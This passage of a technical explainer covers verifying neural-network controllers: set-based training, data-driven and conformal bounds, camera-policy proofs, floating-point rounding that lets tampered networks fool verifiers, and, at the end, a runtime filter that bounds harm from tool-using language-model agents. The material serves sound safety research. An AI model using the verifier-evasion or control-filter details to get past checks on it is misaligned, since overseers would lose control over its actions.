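| CROWN-Reach | 135 s, 640 parts | 22 s, 25 parts |
| JuliaReach | not verified | 7.6 s |
| immrax | no result | 33 s, 225 parts |

CORA's run time fell by a factor of about 180, a far larger speedup than any tool achieved between 2025 and 2026. The other tools also did better, including some that represent sets differently, though CORA might have had a special advantage because it and the training both use zonotopes. In Wendl and colleagues' own test, NNV, which uses star sets, could not verify the ordinary policy but verified the set-trained one in 32 minutes. In discrete time, CLIPPER's run time fell from 865 to 106 seconds.

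Across their benchmarks, Wendl and colleagues could verify set-trained policies against sensor errors up to nine times as large as they could for policies trained in other ways. They also compared their method with adversarial training, in which a search finds a damaging error and the policy learns to withstand it. Adversarially trained policies did better against the attack used in training, but their guaranteed worst-case performance, which CORA computed over all possible errors, was no better than that of ordinary policies. Resistance to known attacks is therefore a poor predictor of whether a policy can be verified.

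Set-based training gives up some task performance for better guarantees. The simpler version gave the best guarantees for large errors, but it can do worse than ordinary training when errors are small or absent. For example, a quadrotor that moves only up and down took longer to reach its target height because the policy flew it more slowly. Designers can tune this trade-off through the weights but can't avoid it. The simpler version took 1.6 to 1.9 times as long as ordinary training, and the other took 4 to 5 times as long and needs much more memory.

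The result still needs verification, since training only makes success more likely. Wendl and colleagues also trained a policy for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot used as a standard test in reinforcement learning. The policy withstood attacks better, but they could not compute a guarantee because existing tools don't support the dynamics of such simulators.

A narrow action set is also only a substitute for the real aim, a small reachable set. Suppose the cart follows the policy u = −kx with k between 0 and 1, and its sensor is off by up to 0.05. The sensor error then changes the action by up to 0.05k, and the reachable radius obeys

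r' = (1 − k)r + 0.05k + 0.1,

which settles at r = 0.05 + 0.1/k. Reducing k from 0.5 to 0.25 halves the width of the action set, but it increases the reachable radius from 0.25 to 0.45, because the cart corrects each push more slowly. In this example, the reward would have to counteract the penalty.

*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) describes a training method that penalises growth of the reachable set over many steps. It can train the policy or a learned environment model. At the start of training, an untrained network can produce enormous sets over a long horizon, and the penalty then gives little useful direction. The method stabilises training with a curriculum that moves from easier cases to harder ones.

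For large policies, designers can restrict set-based training to a small part of the network. Huang, Zhang and colleagues did this for a camera-guided robot arm in *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026). They left the large image-processing network unchanged, compressed its output to 32 numbers, and propagated sets only through the small network that turns those numbers into actions. They also replaced two of the small network's components with ones that are easier to bound, including ReLUs in place of a smooth activation function.

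They also measured tightness, which is rarely done. For each policy, they compared the width of the computed action set with the largest deviation an attack could find inside the same input set. The true width lies between the two. For set-trained policies, the computed set was typically 16 times as wide as the attack's result, so it may be many times too wide even after training for tight bounds. For policies trained in three other ways, it was typically more than 500 times as wide.

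On the main task, putting a bowl in a drawer and closing it, set-based training roughly halved the deviations caused by small camera movements, and the policies still succeeded in at least 85% of runs. In a wider test on ten tasks, the set-trained policy reached that success rate on three and the ordinary policy on one. Both reached it only on the bowl task, where the set-trained policy's deviations were slightly larger than the ordinary policy's this time, so the benefit varies between training runs. Applying the penalty to the image network's 1,024 uncompressed outputs instead made the sets narrow, but the robot no longer performed the task reliably.

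## What can be bounded when the model comes from data or the input is an image?

The tools compared so far start from known equations for the environment, and most assume that the policy reads a short list of exact numbers. Many agents meet neither condition. An engineer may have recordings of a machine but no reliable equations for it, and a policy that steers by camera receives thousands of pixel values instead of a position. There are substitutes for both the equations and the exact numbers, but the bounds then depend on how well the recordings or images represent what the agent will encounter.

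### All models that fit the recordings

Suppose an analyst knows that the cart follows x' = ax + w with |w| ≤ 0.1, but doesn't know that a is 0.5. In one recorded step, the cart moves from 1 to 0.53. Since |w| is at most 0.1, a must lie between 0.43 and 0.63. In another step, the cart moves from −0.8 to −0.46, so a lies between 0.45 and 0.7. Only values from 0.45 to 0.63 fit both recordings. Using the largest gives the bound r' = 0.63r + 0.1, which is sound even though the exact value of a is still unknown. Steps that start farther from 0 narrow the range of a more. A step that starts at 0.1 would only narrow it to a width of 2.

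Alanwar, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis from Noisy Data*, do the same for linear systems with many variables, x' = Ax + Bu + w. They collect the recorded states in a matrix X₋, the actions in U₋ and the states that followed in X₊. If someone knew the matrix W of disturbances during the recording, least squares would recover the model as

[A B] = (X₊ − W) · [X₋; U₋]†,

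where the semicolon stacks one matrix on the other and † is the pseudoinverse. Nobody knows W, so they evaluate the formula for every W within the stated limits. The resulting set of models must contain the true one. At each step they multiply the current set of states and actions by this whole set of models, then add the new disturbance.

For the cart, the formula gives values of a from 0.44 to 0.66. This range is slightly too wide because it includes pairs of pushes that no single a could explain. A second version of the method excludes them. On a five-variable system with 30 recorded steps, the second version gave tighter sets but took 12 seconds, while the first took less than 0.01.

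The recorded actions also have to vary. If the policy always chose u = −0.5x during the recording, an analyst cannot separate the effect of the action from that of the state. The analyst could still bound that one closed loop, but would need new recordings to assess a retrained policy.

Nonlinear systems require more assumptions. Alanwar and colleagues fit a linear model, add the range of errors found in the data, and add a margin for states between the recorded ones. The margin depends on L, a limit on how steeply the system's response can change, and δ, the largest distance from any reachable state to the nearest recorded one. The response at an unrecorded state then differs from the nearest recorded response by at most Lδ. L is hard to obtain because even noise-free recordings can miss the steepest change, so an estimate from them may be too low. A small δ is also hard to obtain because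 it requires recordings throughout the region, and the number needed grows exponentially with the number of state variables, as it does for a grid.

A wrong assumption about the form of the equations can make the bound false. In a simulated chemical reactor, the method for linear systems produced sets that did not contain the reachable sets computed from the true model, because the reactor is nonlinear.

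### Enlarging the disturbance until the model fits

The method above needs a limit on the disturbance in advance. **Conformance** methods take that limit from data. *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lützow, Urbano and colleagues, 2026) starts with a model that predicts a single course of events. It then adds a disturbance large enough for the model's reachable sets to contain every recorded output, while keeping those sets as small as possible.

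Suppose an engineer believes that the cart follows x' = 0.5x + w but does not know a limit on w. The model predicts 0.5 and −0.4 for the two recorded steps, so its errors are 0.03 and 0.06. The smallest symmetric limit on w that covers both errors is 0.06. The table compares the radii that result from the same two recordings.

| Step | True radius | All models that fit, with the limit 0.1 given | Conformant model, with the limit 0.06 from data |
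|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| Long run | 0.2 | 0.27 | 0.12 |

The conformant model is too optimistic because neither recorded push came close to 0.1. If harm began at 0.25 at step 3, an analysis of this model would wrongly report that the cart is safe. According to *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024), safety results carry over from a model to the real system if and only if the model's reachable sets contain everything the real system could produce, but measurements can confirm this only for the recorded samples.

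Covering each step separately is also too weak for some requirements. Suppose a single disturbance moves a sensor reading to either −1 or 1, where it stays. A model whose reading switches from 1 to −1 has the right reachable set at every step, although the real reading never switches. *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, 2026) therefore distinguishes three kinds of conformance. Reachset conformance covers the outputs at each step, which is enough to show that the system never enters an unsafe set. Trace conformance requires the model to reproduce whole sequences of outputs, so it also supports requirements about the order of events. Simulation conformance requires it to reproduce the sequence of internal states as well. For each kind, a linear program finds the disturbance sets.

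Engineers can fit a model to each part of a machine separately. Lützow and Urbano's team proved that reachset conformance still holds when the parts are connected in series, in parallel or in a feedback loop, and they tested the approach on a car's brake system. A machine with five parts, each in four variants, needs 20 analyses instead of 4⁵ = 1,024. The approach also works for a supplier's component whose inner workings are secret, because it needs only the component's inputs and outputs.

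Neither approach covers a mechanism that left no trace in the recordings. Suppose the floor slopes away beyond 1.5 and no recorded run went that far. The method that keeps all fitting models still gives predictions there, but they rely on the same equation applying. The same is true of the conformant model, whose disturbance limit was learned on the flat floor. More recordings from the flat floor would not reveal the slope.

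### From recorded runs to failure rates

Recorded runs can also support a statement about how often the agent fails. If each run fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that N runs all succeed is (1 − p)ᴺ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

p ≈ −ln(0.05)/N ≈ 3/N.

N runs without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is at most about 3/N. For 3,000 runs, this bound is 0.1%. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes three million runs without a failure.

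The **scenario approach** extends this to quantities that the analyst tunes to the data, such as disturbance limits. Suppose the analyst solves a convex optimisation problem with d unknowns, in which each of N independent runs adds a constraint. The solution satisfies all recorded runs, but a new run may violate it. The probability that its violation rate exceeds ε is at most

Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, summed over i = 0, ..., d − 1,

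where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of N. With one unknown, the sum reduces to (1 − ε)ᴺ, which gives the 3/N rule again. With ten unknowns and 3,000 runs, the limit at 95% confidence rises from 0.1% to about 0.52%, because a solution with more freedom can fit the recorded runs more closely.

Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff bound the effective dimension of their linear programs and use that bound to derive guarantees for unseen runs. In tests on two simulated systems and an industrial robot, their models covered unseen behaviour more reliably than simpler methods, and their sets were of similar size or smaller.

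**Conformal prediction** needs no optimisation problem. The analyst gives each of n recorded runs a score, for example the largest distance between the predicted and the actual path. For a permitted miss rate α, the limit is the k-th smallest score, with

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. For 99 runs and α = 5%, k is 95. If the 95th smallest score is 0.2 metres, a tube of that radius around the predicted path contains the whole of the next run with a probability of at least 95%. The reason is that the new score is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it has at least a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95.

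That argument requires the runs to be **exchangeable**, meaning that every order of the old and new runs is equally likely. Independent runs under the same conditions satisfy this. Successive moments within one run generally don't, and neither do summer recordings used to predict winter driving. Retraining the policy also breaks the assumption, because the new runs come from a different agent.

The two methods also give different guarantees when the limit is the largest of N scores. Conformal prediction guarantees a miss rate of at most 1/(N + 1) on average over all the recordings the analyst might have made. The scenario bound says with 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most 3/N for the recordings actually made.

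All these numbers describe frequencies under the sampled conditions, whereas a reachable set bounds the worst case. In the first section's example, where about one random run in 300,000 ends in harm, ten thousand runs without a failure would give an upper limit of 0.03% on the failure rate. That limit holds only for random pushes. If a steady wind instead pushed at full strength in one direction, every push would stay within the range assumed for the reachable set, so the set already covers this case. But the cart would now reach harm from all the starts on one side that the backward analysis found unsafe, which make up 4% of the starting interval.

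### Why a set of images has no formula

For a camera-guided policy, the analyst needs the set of images that the camera could produce at each state. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) gives the example of all images that show a car five metres ahead. These images vary with the car's appearance, the weather and everything else on the road, and nobody has a usable mathematical description of the set.

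A box around one photograph, as in the robustness benchmarks, covers small changes to each pixel but not a new skid mark or a different time of day. A box wide enough for all real images would also contain many meaningless ones, and the policy could choose almost any action for some of them. One alternative is to bound the error of the position estimate, as Lin and colleagues did for the taxiing aircraft.

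The **surrogate** approach replaces the camera with a learned image generator G. It takes the state x and a few further numbers z, called latent variables, which stand for everything else that affects the picture. The closed loop becomes

x(k+1) = f(x(k), π(G(x(k), z(k)))), with each z(k) in a box Z.

The generator and policy together form one network with only a few inputs, and z acts as a disturbance. The pixels are internal values of that network, so existing verifiers can handle the loop.

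### Keeping an aircraft on the runway

Katz, Corso and colleagues introduced the approach in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) and applied it to the taxiing aircraft from the backward analysis. They reduced images from a flight simulator to 8 × 16 grey pixels and trained a generator on 10,000 of them. That generator was too complex for their verifier, so they trained a simpler one, with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, to imitate it.

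They divided the aircraft's possible sideways offsets and headings into 128 × 128 cells, bounded the steering angle in each cell and searched the resulting graph. From any start within 10 metres of the centreline and 10° of the right heading, the reachable set shrank to a small region near the centreline within 16 seconds. That region was invariant, so the result holds indefinitely.

The choice of generator affects what such a proof covers. Katz and colleagues also trained a simple generator in the usual way, against a second network trained to distinguish real images from generated ones. It produced only views between the dashes of the centreline, so a proof using it would have left out every image that shows a dash. To detect such gaps, they used a verifier to find the closest generated image to each training image. They also restricted the latent variables to ±0.8 instead of the ±1 used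 in training, because the generator often produced flawed images near the edges of the training range.

Cai and colleagues tightened the analysis by putting the aircraft's motion into the same computation as the networks, which keeps the correlation between state and action. They also joined two control periods into one computation before rounding the result to cells. The final region shrank from 661 cells with the older method to 240. Computing time rose from 51 hours with one period per computation to 3,955 hours with two. Their first attempt with α,β-CROWN failed because its initial bound on the steering angle was loose enough to include values where the tangent in the equations is infinite.

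### Braking for an obstacle

In the second test by Cai and colleagues, a car must stop before a stationary obstacle up to 60 metres away, from speeds of up to 30 m/s. The policy acts 20 times a second on 32 × 32-pixel images. One version uses greyscale images and has eight convolutional layers across the generator and policy. The other uses colour images and has 22 convolutional layers and two attention layers, the building blocks of transformers.

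Analysing one control period at a time verified none of the 10,000 cells, not even those where the car is far away and almost stationary. The cells are 0.6 metres long, and a slow car covers a few centimetres or less per period. Some point in each cell can still cross into the next one, so the abstraction contains a run in which a car with a speed below 0.3 m/s advances a whole cell every 0.05 seconds, which is 12 m/s. Joining three periods verified 2,669 cells and left 3,868 undecided. Slowing the policy to ten decisions a second left only 7.4% undecided, but it made the car slightly less safe, and the proofs apply only to the slower policy.

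In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) decided the rest of the grey version at the original rate. They decided more than half of the verified cells by combining forward and backward analysis, as FABRIC does.

| Analysis, 20 decisions per second | Image generator | Verified | Unsafe | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
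| Cai and colleagues | grey, 430,000 parameters | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| Akinwande and colleagues | same | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| Akinwande and colleagues | colour, 29,000 parameters | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

The grey version took 1,043 GPU-hours. The colour version had taken 550, with nearly all of its undecided cells still to be analysed. The horizon is 238 decisions, or 11.9 seconds.

Much of this result would hold for any policy. In the equations that Akinwande and colleagues list, the car slows at 2.53 m/s² without braking and at 7.93 m/s² with full braking. So the car stops in time from about 39% of the starting states whatever the policy does, and crashes from about 32% even under full braking. The camera and the policy affect the outcome only in the remaining 30% or so.

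A more accurate vision network can also be harder to verify. For the colour version, Akinwande and colleagues replaced the original attention network with a convolutional one of 98,000 parameters. In a trial of ten GPU-hours, they verified 120 cells with the convolutional network and only 10 with an attention network of the original size, 1.73 million parameters. But the attention network's average error in estimating distance was 0.17 metres, compared with 0.38 metres for the convolutional one.

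### What a proof about generated images depends on

These proofs cover the images that the generator can produce from the permitted latent variables. For the grey braking problem, Cai and colleagues list a standard normal distribution for the four latent variables but restrict each to ±0.01 for verification, a range that contains only about four in a billion random draws. The grey generator's images also match simulated camera frames poorly, scoring 0.449 on a similarity scale where identical images score 1. The grey version was fully solved, but its images are less faithful than the other version's.

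The colour generator scored 0.823. Its single latent variable represents the height of the sun, from 0° to 90°, which makes the scope of the proof easier to state. The proof does not cover rain or a dirty lens, and Akinwande and colleagues note that no formal guarantee connects the generator to a real camera.

A proof based on generated images also holds for real ones if, at every state the agent meets, the policy's action for the real image lies within the bounds computed for the generated ones. The images don't have to match pixel by pixel. Analysts can test this condition on real images taken at known states. If 3,000 independent images all pass, the 3/N rule limits the share of failing images to 0.1%. But a braking run can use 238 images, so up to about a quarter of runs could still contain one that the proof doesn't cover. To limit the share of such runs to 0.1%, analysts would have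 to test 3,000 complete runs, and all would have to pass.

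## When can a proven bound be false of the deployed agent?

A proof about a closed loop describes a policy that has exact real-valued weights and acts at stated times. The deployed agent is a program running on a particular machine. It rounds its numbers and may act slightly early or late. The software that produces the proof may also have bugs. Any of these can make a bound false of the agent even if the environment model is perfect.

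### Rounding and the order of addition

The common 32-bit number format, float32, keeps 24 binary digits. Just above 2²⁴ it can represent only even numbers, so adding 1 to 2²⁴ gives 2²⁴ again. The result of a sum therefore depends on the order:

(2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ = 0, but (2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1 = 1.

In the 64-bit format, both orders give 1. A neuron may add up thousands of products, and there are more than 34 million ways to add even ten numbers two at a time. The order depends on the hardware, the software library and how many inputs the machine processes at once. On parallel processors it can change from run to run.

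Careful verifiers allow for rounding in their own calculations by rounding lower limits down and upper limits up, so that the interval contains the exact real-valued output. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, proved that the interval can still miss the output a machine computes. Suppose a neuron computes 1 + 1 + 2²⁴. A verifier that adds from the left gets 2 and then 2²⁴ + 2, both without rounding, so its interval contains only that number. A machine that starts with 2²⁴ and adds the ones separately gets 2²⁴, which lies outside the interval. They call a verifier theoretically sound if it bounds the real-valued output and practically sound if it bounds what the machine computes. They claim that no verifier they know of is practically sound in general.

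To test this, they took an ordinary classifier of handwritten digits and added a neuron that computes a sum of this kind. The neuron's value depends on the precision or order of the machine's additions, whatever the input image. With one value the classifier works normally, and with the other it misclassifies nearly every image. On a GPU with the PyTorch library, one such network classified 98.11% of test images correctly when it processed ten at a time, and 0.11% when it processed them one by one.

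Szász and colleagues then ran eight verifiers in ten configurations, including β-CROWN. A verifier passed if it refused to certify any of 100 images.

| The switch responds to | Machine settings that triggered it | Verifier configurations that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 1 of 2 | 10 of 10 |
| Order, easy to detect | 5 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| Order, harder | 1 of 8 | 6 of 10 |
| Order, hardest | 0 of 8 | 10 of 10 |

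They attribute the four successes on the third network to luck, such as those verifiers happening to compute wider intervals. The last row is weaker evidence than the others because no machine setting triggered the switch. Szász and colleagues reply that nobody can list every order a complex system might use, so a verifier should cover them all.

Covering every order in which the machine might add is hard. If the machine always adds in one known order, interval arithmetic in that order and precision is sound in practice. Otherwise the verifier must find the orders that give the lowest and highest results, and simple rules don't find them. Adding 2²⁴, 1.25, 1.25 and 1.25 from largest to smallest gives 2²⁴ + 6, while the reverse order gives 2²⁴ + 4. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the lowest and highest results is NP-hard in general. The similar problem of finding the order with the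 smallest worst-case error is known to be NP-hard. A verifier would have to find both results for every neuron, in addition to verifying the real-valued network, which is already difficult.

### Bounding every order at once

A verifier can avoid the search by accepting a looser bound. In a sum of n products, the rounding error is at most

((1 + u)ⁿ − 1) × (the sum of the products' absolute values),

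where u is the largest relative error of one operation, 2⁻²⁴ in float32. This holds for every order. (It leaves out a tiny extra term for numbers close to zero.) For 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, the absolute values add up to about 2²⁵ and the factor is about 3 × 2⁻²⁴, so the allowance is about 6. That covers both possible results, 0 and 1.

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, builds a robustness check on this bound. The check starts from the margin by which the winning class outscores another class. If the margin changes by at most L per unit of change in the input, and it exceeds Lε, then no change of size ε can reverse the order of the two scores. But the limit L holds only for the real-valued network, since rounding can shift the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray's condition therefore subtracts two allowances:

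machine's margin − Lε − E₁ − E₂ > 0.

E₁ bounds the effect of rounding at the original input, and E₂ bounds it at every permitted altered input.

Murray first tested whether these allowances are needed, using an earlier certifier that is formally verified and calculates with exact fractions. For ordinary float32 networks, it issued false certificates only for changes between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, which are far too small to matter. A search at the usual sizes found no false certificates. Murray then altered a digit classifier so that its last hidden layer adds a million to every neuron and its output layer subtracts the effect. Accuracy barely changed, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images, but at least 24 of those certificates were false. For a photo classifier altered in the same way, at least 7.9% were false. So rounding seems to matter little for ordinary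 networks of this kind, but a proof in real arithmetic can't distinguish them from networks that someone has tampered with.

The new check rejected every one of these false certificates, at a cost that varies widely:

| Task (float32) | Certified, real arithmetic | Certified, with rounding | With rounding and measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
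| Letters and digits (EMNIST, 62 classes) | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| Particle physics (HIGGS) | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| Small photos (CIFAR-10) | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

For the last column, Murray also runs the network in 64 bits and measures how far the float32 values deviate from that run. The result is still a proof because the check adds a worst-case bound on the 64-bit run's error.

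The check loses no certificates to rounding in 64-bit arithmetic, but it certifies nothing in 16-bit arithmetic. With 3,072 inputs and u = 2⁻¹¹, the rounding allowance is about 3.5 times the sum of the absolute values. ERAN, an older verifier that accounts for rounding, also certified nothing in 16 bits. In float32 it kept 99.6% of its real-arithmetic results on MNIST but only 1.3% to 70% on four other image tasks, even though Murray's set-up understated ERAN's rounding errors.

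Murray checked the theory in the proof assistant Rocq, but the certifier is about 2,000 lines of unverified Python. The theory assumes the machine rounds every operation in the standard way. It doesn't cover fused operations or code written for particular chips. Murray ran the networks outside TensorFlow because that library replaces very small float32 numbers with zero.

Most of the tools in the earlier sections make no such allowance. Murray lists α,β-CROWN, CORA, NNV, nnenum and NeuralSAT among the verifiers that assume real arithmetic throughout. In a closed loop, an analyst could add the allowance as a disturbance on the action. For the cart, a rounding error of at most e = 10⁻⁶ in the correction raises the long-run limit only from 0.2 to 0.200002. But e must bound the error at every reachable state, and in a network with a hidden switch it could be as large as the whole range of actions.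 If a policy picks the action with the best score, a tiny error can change the choice when two scores nearly tie, so the analysis must allow for both actions.

### Wrong verdicts from verifiers

In VNN-COMP 2026, eight of the 13 tools returned at least one result that the organisers counted as incorrect. Ladner and colleagues list, for example, 955 such results for Agate, 94 for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum, two for SobolBox and one for CORA. These totals also include "falsified" verdicts without a valid counterexample. Agate's developer reports that a last-minute bug corrupted the tool's counterexamples. An error of that kind causes a false alarm, whereas a false proof could lead people to deploy an unsafe agent.

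A low error count is weak evidence that a tool is sound. SobolBox samples inputs, searches around the most promising ones, and reports "verified" if the outputs it finds stay clear of the unsafe region. Its developer calls these verdicts unsound because the search can miss the worst input, but the tool still received credit for 204 proofs.

The organisers usually don't know the right answer, so they penalise a false proof only if another tool produces a valid counterexample. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that violated the stated limits by a small tolerance, so a proof and a counterexample for the same property could both count as correct. Under the 2026 rules, the input must meet its limits exactly. A counterexample whose output misses by up to 10⁻⁴ still earns points, but the organisers can't use it to penalise another tool's proof. They compute the output in floating point with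 one fixed version of a standard program, so a verdict very close to the boundary may still depend on rounding.

Some benchmarks have answers known in advance. *SoundnessBench* (2024) trains networks to be wrong at chosen points and right almost everywhere else, so the counterexamples are hidden. It contains 26 networks with 206 hidden counterexamples, and it exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. Every property in the version used in 2025 was false, so any "verified" verdict probably indicates a bug, as Kaulen and colleagues note. The benchmark that encodes 3-SAT puzzles has 50 true and 50 false properties, so it can catch verifiers that accept false properties or reject true ones.

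### Proofs that a small program can check

The alternative to testing a verifier is to require it to give evidence for each verdict. A counterexample is already such evidence for a "falsified" verdict. For a "verified" verdict, the tool would output a **proof certificate**, a record that a much simpler program can check.

An earlier example asked for the minimum of 2x − y over a box from −1 to 1 in both directions, given that x − y ≥ 0. The certificate for the bound −1 is the single multiplier β = 1. The checker computes

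2x − y − 1·(x − y) = x ≥ −1

and accepts. The verifier may have found β by gradient ascent on a GPU, with rounding errors and possibly with bugs, but none of that affects the check. For a whole branch-and-bound run, the certificate would list every case with its multipliers. The checker would confirm in exact fractions that each case's bound holds and that the cases together cover the input box. Only the checker then has to be correct, and it may be small enough for someone to verify formally.

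The main drawback is that the certificate grows with the number of cases, which can be exponential. Ladner and colleagues cite a growing body of research on such proofs, but requiring them in the competition is only a longer-term goal. In 2026, tools could still earn points for proofs without certificates.

A certificate also doesn't cover rounding errors unless its inequalities include them. The certifier in Murray's first experiment was formally verified and used exact arithmetic, but it still produced false certificates for the running network.

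### When the policy acts

Policies in the ARCH-COMP competition hold each action for a full control period, while immrax treats them as reacting continuously, which can change the verdict. In the competition's single-pendulum problem, a rod starts tilted 1.0 to 1.175 radians from upright. The policy, which acts every 0.05 seconds, must keep the tilt between 0 and 1 radian from 0.5 to 1 second. According to Sasaki and colleagues, CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all verified that it does. With continuous action, immrax found a violation, because a run from the upper corner of the starting set is still outside the permitted range at 0.5 seconds.

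A policy that reacts less often can do better, as a simple example shows. Suppose dx/dt = u, the policy sets u = −x, x starts at 1, and x must be at most 0.3 after one second. If the policy acts continuously, x falls only to e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37, which violates the requirement. If it acts every half second, it holds each correction constant instead of weakening it as x falls, so x drops to 0.5 and then to 0.25, which meets the requirement. The pendulum result may have a similar cause.

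The error can also go the other way. If the policy in this example acts every 2.5 seconds, each period multiplies x by 1 − 2.5 = −1.5, so the state swings further from zero each time. A proof that assumes continuous action would wrongly imply that this system is stable. A delay can also make the system unstable. With a period of 1.5 seconds, x halves in size and changes sign each time, but if every action arrives one period late, x grows without limit.

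The pendulum disagreement was a false alarm for an agent that acts at sampled times. For such an agent, immrax's proofs on other problems need a further argument to bound the effect of holding each action between samples.

A proof can cover uncertain timing if the model includes it. If the period in the example can be anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6 seconds, each period multiplies x by a factor between 0.4 and 0.6, so x always shrinks. The car proof in KeYmaera X similarly covers every reaction time up to T.

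### What proof can close and what needs measurement

A proof can account for rounding whatever order the additions are done in, and for every control period within stated limits. Certificates can remove most of the need to trust the verifier. But each of these proofs assumes something about the machine, such as standard rounding or a maximum delay. Murray ran experiments to test whether the program running the networks rounds as the theory assumes. Measurement is also needed to check whether the environment model fits the real system.

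Measurements support a premise only for the settings they were made in. The digit classifier that worked on a GPU with ten images at a time would have passed any number of tests in that setting, then failed when the operator switched to single images. Testing more images in the original setting would not have revealed the problem, because the images didn't cause it. Tests therefore have to use the same hardware, software and batch size as the deployed agent, and have to be repeated if any of these change.

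Engineers can also change the deployment to suit the proof. They can fix the precision and the order of additions, which makes interval bounds sound if the verifier follows the same order. Szász and colleagues also point to fixed-point arithmetic, which stores numbers as scaled integers and lets a designer bound the rounding error. These restrictions may slow the agent down, but they let engineers enforce what the proof assumes about the machine's behaviour.

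## Can the reach of a language-model agent be bounded?

A language model becomes an agent when a program lets it call tools, such as commands that read files, send email or transfer money. The model is the policy, its tool calls are the actions, and the software that carries them out is the environment.

Verifiers of small policies push sets of inputs through the network, which does not work for a language-model agent. In VNN-COMP 2026, the winning verifier failed on more than a third of the cases for vision transformers with about 70,000 parameters, and a small language model with 7 billion parameters is about 100,000 times as large. An analyst can put a box around the few numbers that a car's policy reads, but no box describes every web page or email that an agent might read. The model's choice also depends on the whole transcript of the task, which grows with every call and reply.

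Even a perfect verifier would help little, because for almost any call, some possible transcript would probably lead the model to propose it. The tightest sound bound on the model's output would then be close to "any available call". An analyst therefore loses little by bounding what any model could do through its permitted calls instead of analysing the model.

For the car in the backward analysis, a bound covering every policy soon became too wide to use. A software agent is easier to bound because a program between the model and its tools can block calls, so the designer can narrow the permitted actions until the bound is acceptable.

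### A filter that works for any model

Baheri and Wei (2026) describe such a filter in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*. They apply predicate abstraction to the transcript, with predicates such as "has permission to write", "is inside a protected folder" and "an irreversible call has executed". The actions are a finite list of tool-call types. One of them, HALT, hands control to a person and ends the task safely.

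Harm is irreversible in this model, so once the loop enters an unsafe state it stays there. The aim is to bound the probability that this happens within T calls. For each abstract state, the filter lists the permitted actions, which always include HALT. The filter checks only the calls, so the language model can use the whole transcript, act at random or follow an attacker's instructions.

Nobody knows the exact probability of each outcome of a call, but operators usually have logs. For each pair of state and action, an engineer lists the possible next states, and the logs show how often each one occurred. Baheri and Wei then allow for every set of probabilities whose total absolute difference from the logged frequencies is at most

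β = √( (2/n) · ln( (2ᵏ − 2)·R/δ ) ),

where n is the number of logged outcomes for the pair, k the number of possible next states (at least two), R the number of pairs to estimate, and δ the permitted chance that the true probabilities lie outside these limits for any pair.

Suppose a "write" call can either cause harm or not, so k = 2. With n = 4,000, R = 15 and δ = 0.05,

β = √(0.0005 · ln 600) ≈ 0.057.

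Moving probability from one outcome to another changes both, so at most half of β, or 0.028, can move to the harmful outcome. Even if none of the 4,000 logged calls caused harm, the bound still allows a 2.8% risk per call. A model that could repeat the call ten times might then cause harm with a probability of up to 25%. Lowering this ten-call limit to 5% would take about 122,000 logged calls. The formula is loose here. If the outcomes are independent, an exact calculation in the style of the 3/N rule gives a limit of 0.14% per call at the same confidence, about 20 times lower.

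Which calls appear in the logs depends on how earlier calls turned out, so the number of observations is not independent of the results. Baheri and Wei therefore fix n for each pair before looking at the data and use only the first n outcomes. If a pair has fewer than n, they assume nothing about its probabilities and allow for the possibility that the worst outcome on the engineer's list is certain.

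The rest is worst-case value iteration, as for interval models, except that the choices are the calls the filter permits. With confidence 1 − δ, the result is an upper bound on the risk from any model behind the filter. An operator can replace the model without repeating the calculation, provided the tools, permissions and predicates stay the same.

The algorithm looks for a good filter by first permitting every action, then forbidding one at a time until the risk is within a chosen budget. It gives priority to actions whose removal greatly reduces the risk and that a competent agent rarely needs. A filter within the budget always exists, since one that permits only HALT has zero risk, but the algorithm isn't guaranteed to find the least restrictive one.

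### Tests on a grid and a file system

Baheri and Wei first used a grid of 49 cells, where they could compute the exact risk. The nine cells in the middle are unsafe, and a move goes wrong 16% of the time. Without a filter, the worst policy reaches the unsafe cells almost surely within 16 moves. With a filter built from 12,000 logged episodes and a risk budget of 0.10, the certified risk was 0.072, a sound bound but eight times the exact worst-case risk of 0.009.

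That looseness also restricts the agent. The filter forbade 50.5% of the actions in live states, compared with 25.5% if the method could have used all the logged outcomes instead of only the first n. More data lowered the certified risk for the same filter, from 0.189 with 3,000 episodes to 0.023 with 120,000. Another test built a new filter from each of 100 independent sets of logs at each of two sizes, and the exact risk stayed below the certified risk every time.

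In the second environment, an agent must get confirmation and then make an authorised change to a protected folder. Harm can follow if the agent changes permissions before confirmation, or deletes something elsewhere and then sends a message. The logs came from a competent scripted agent that never did either, so they contained no examples of harm.

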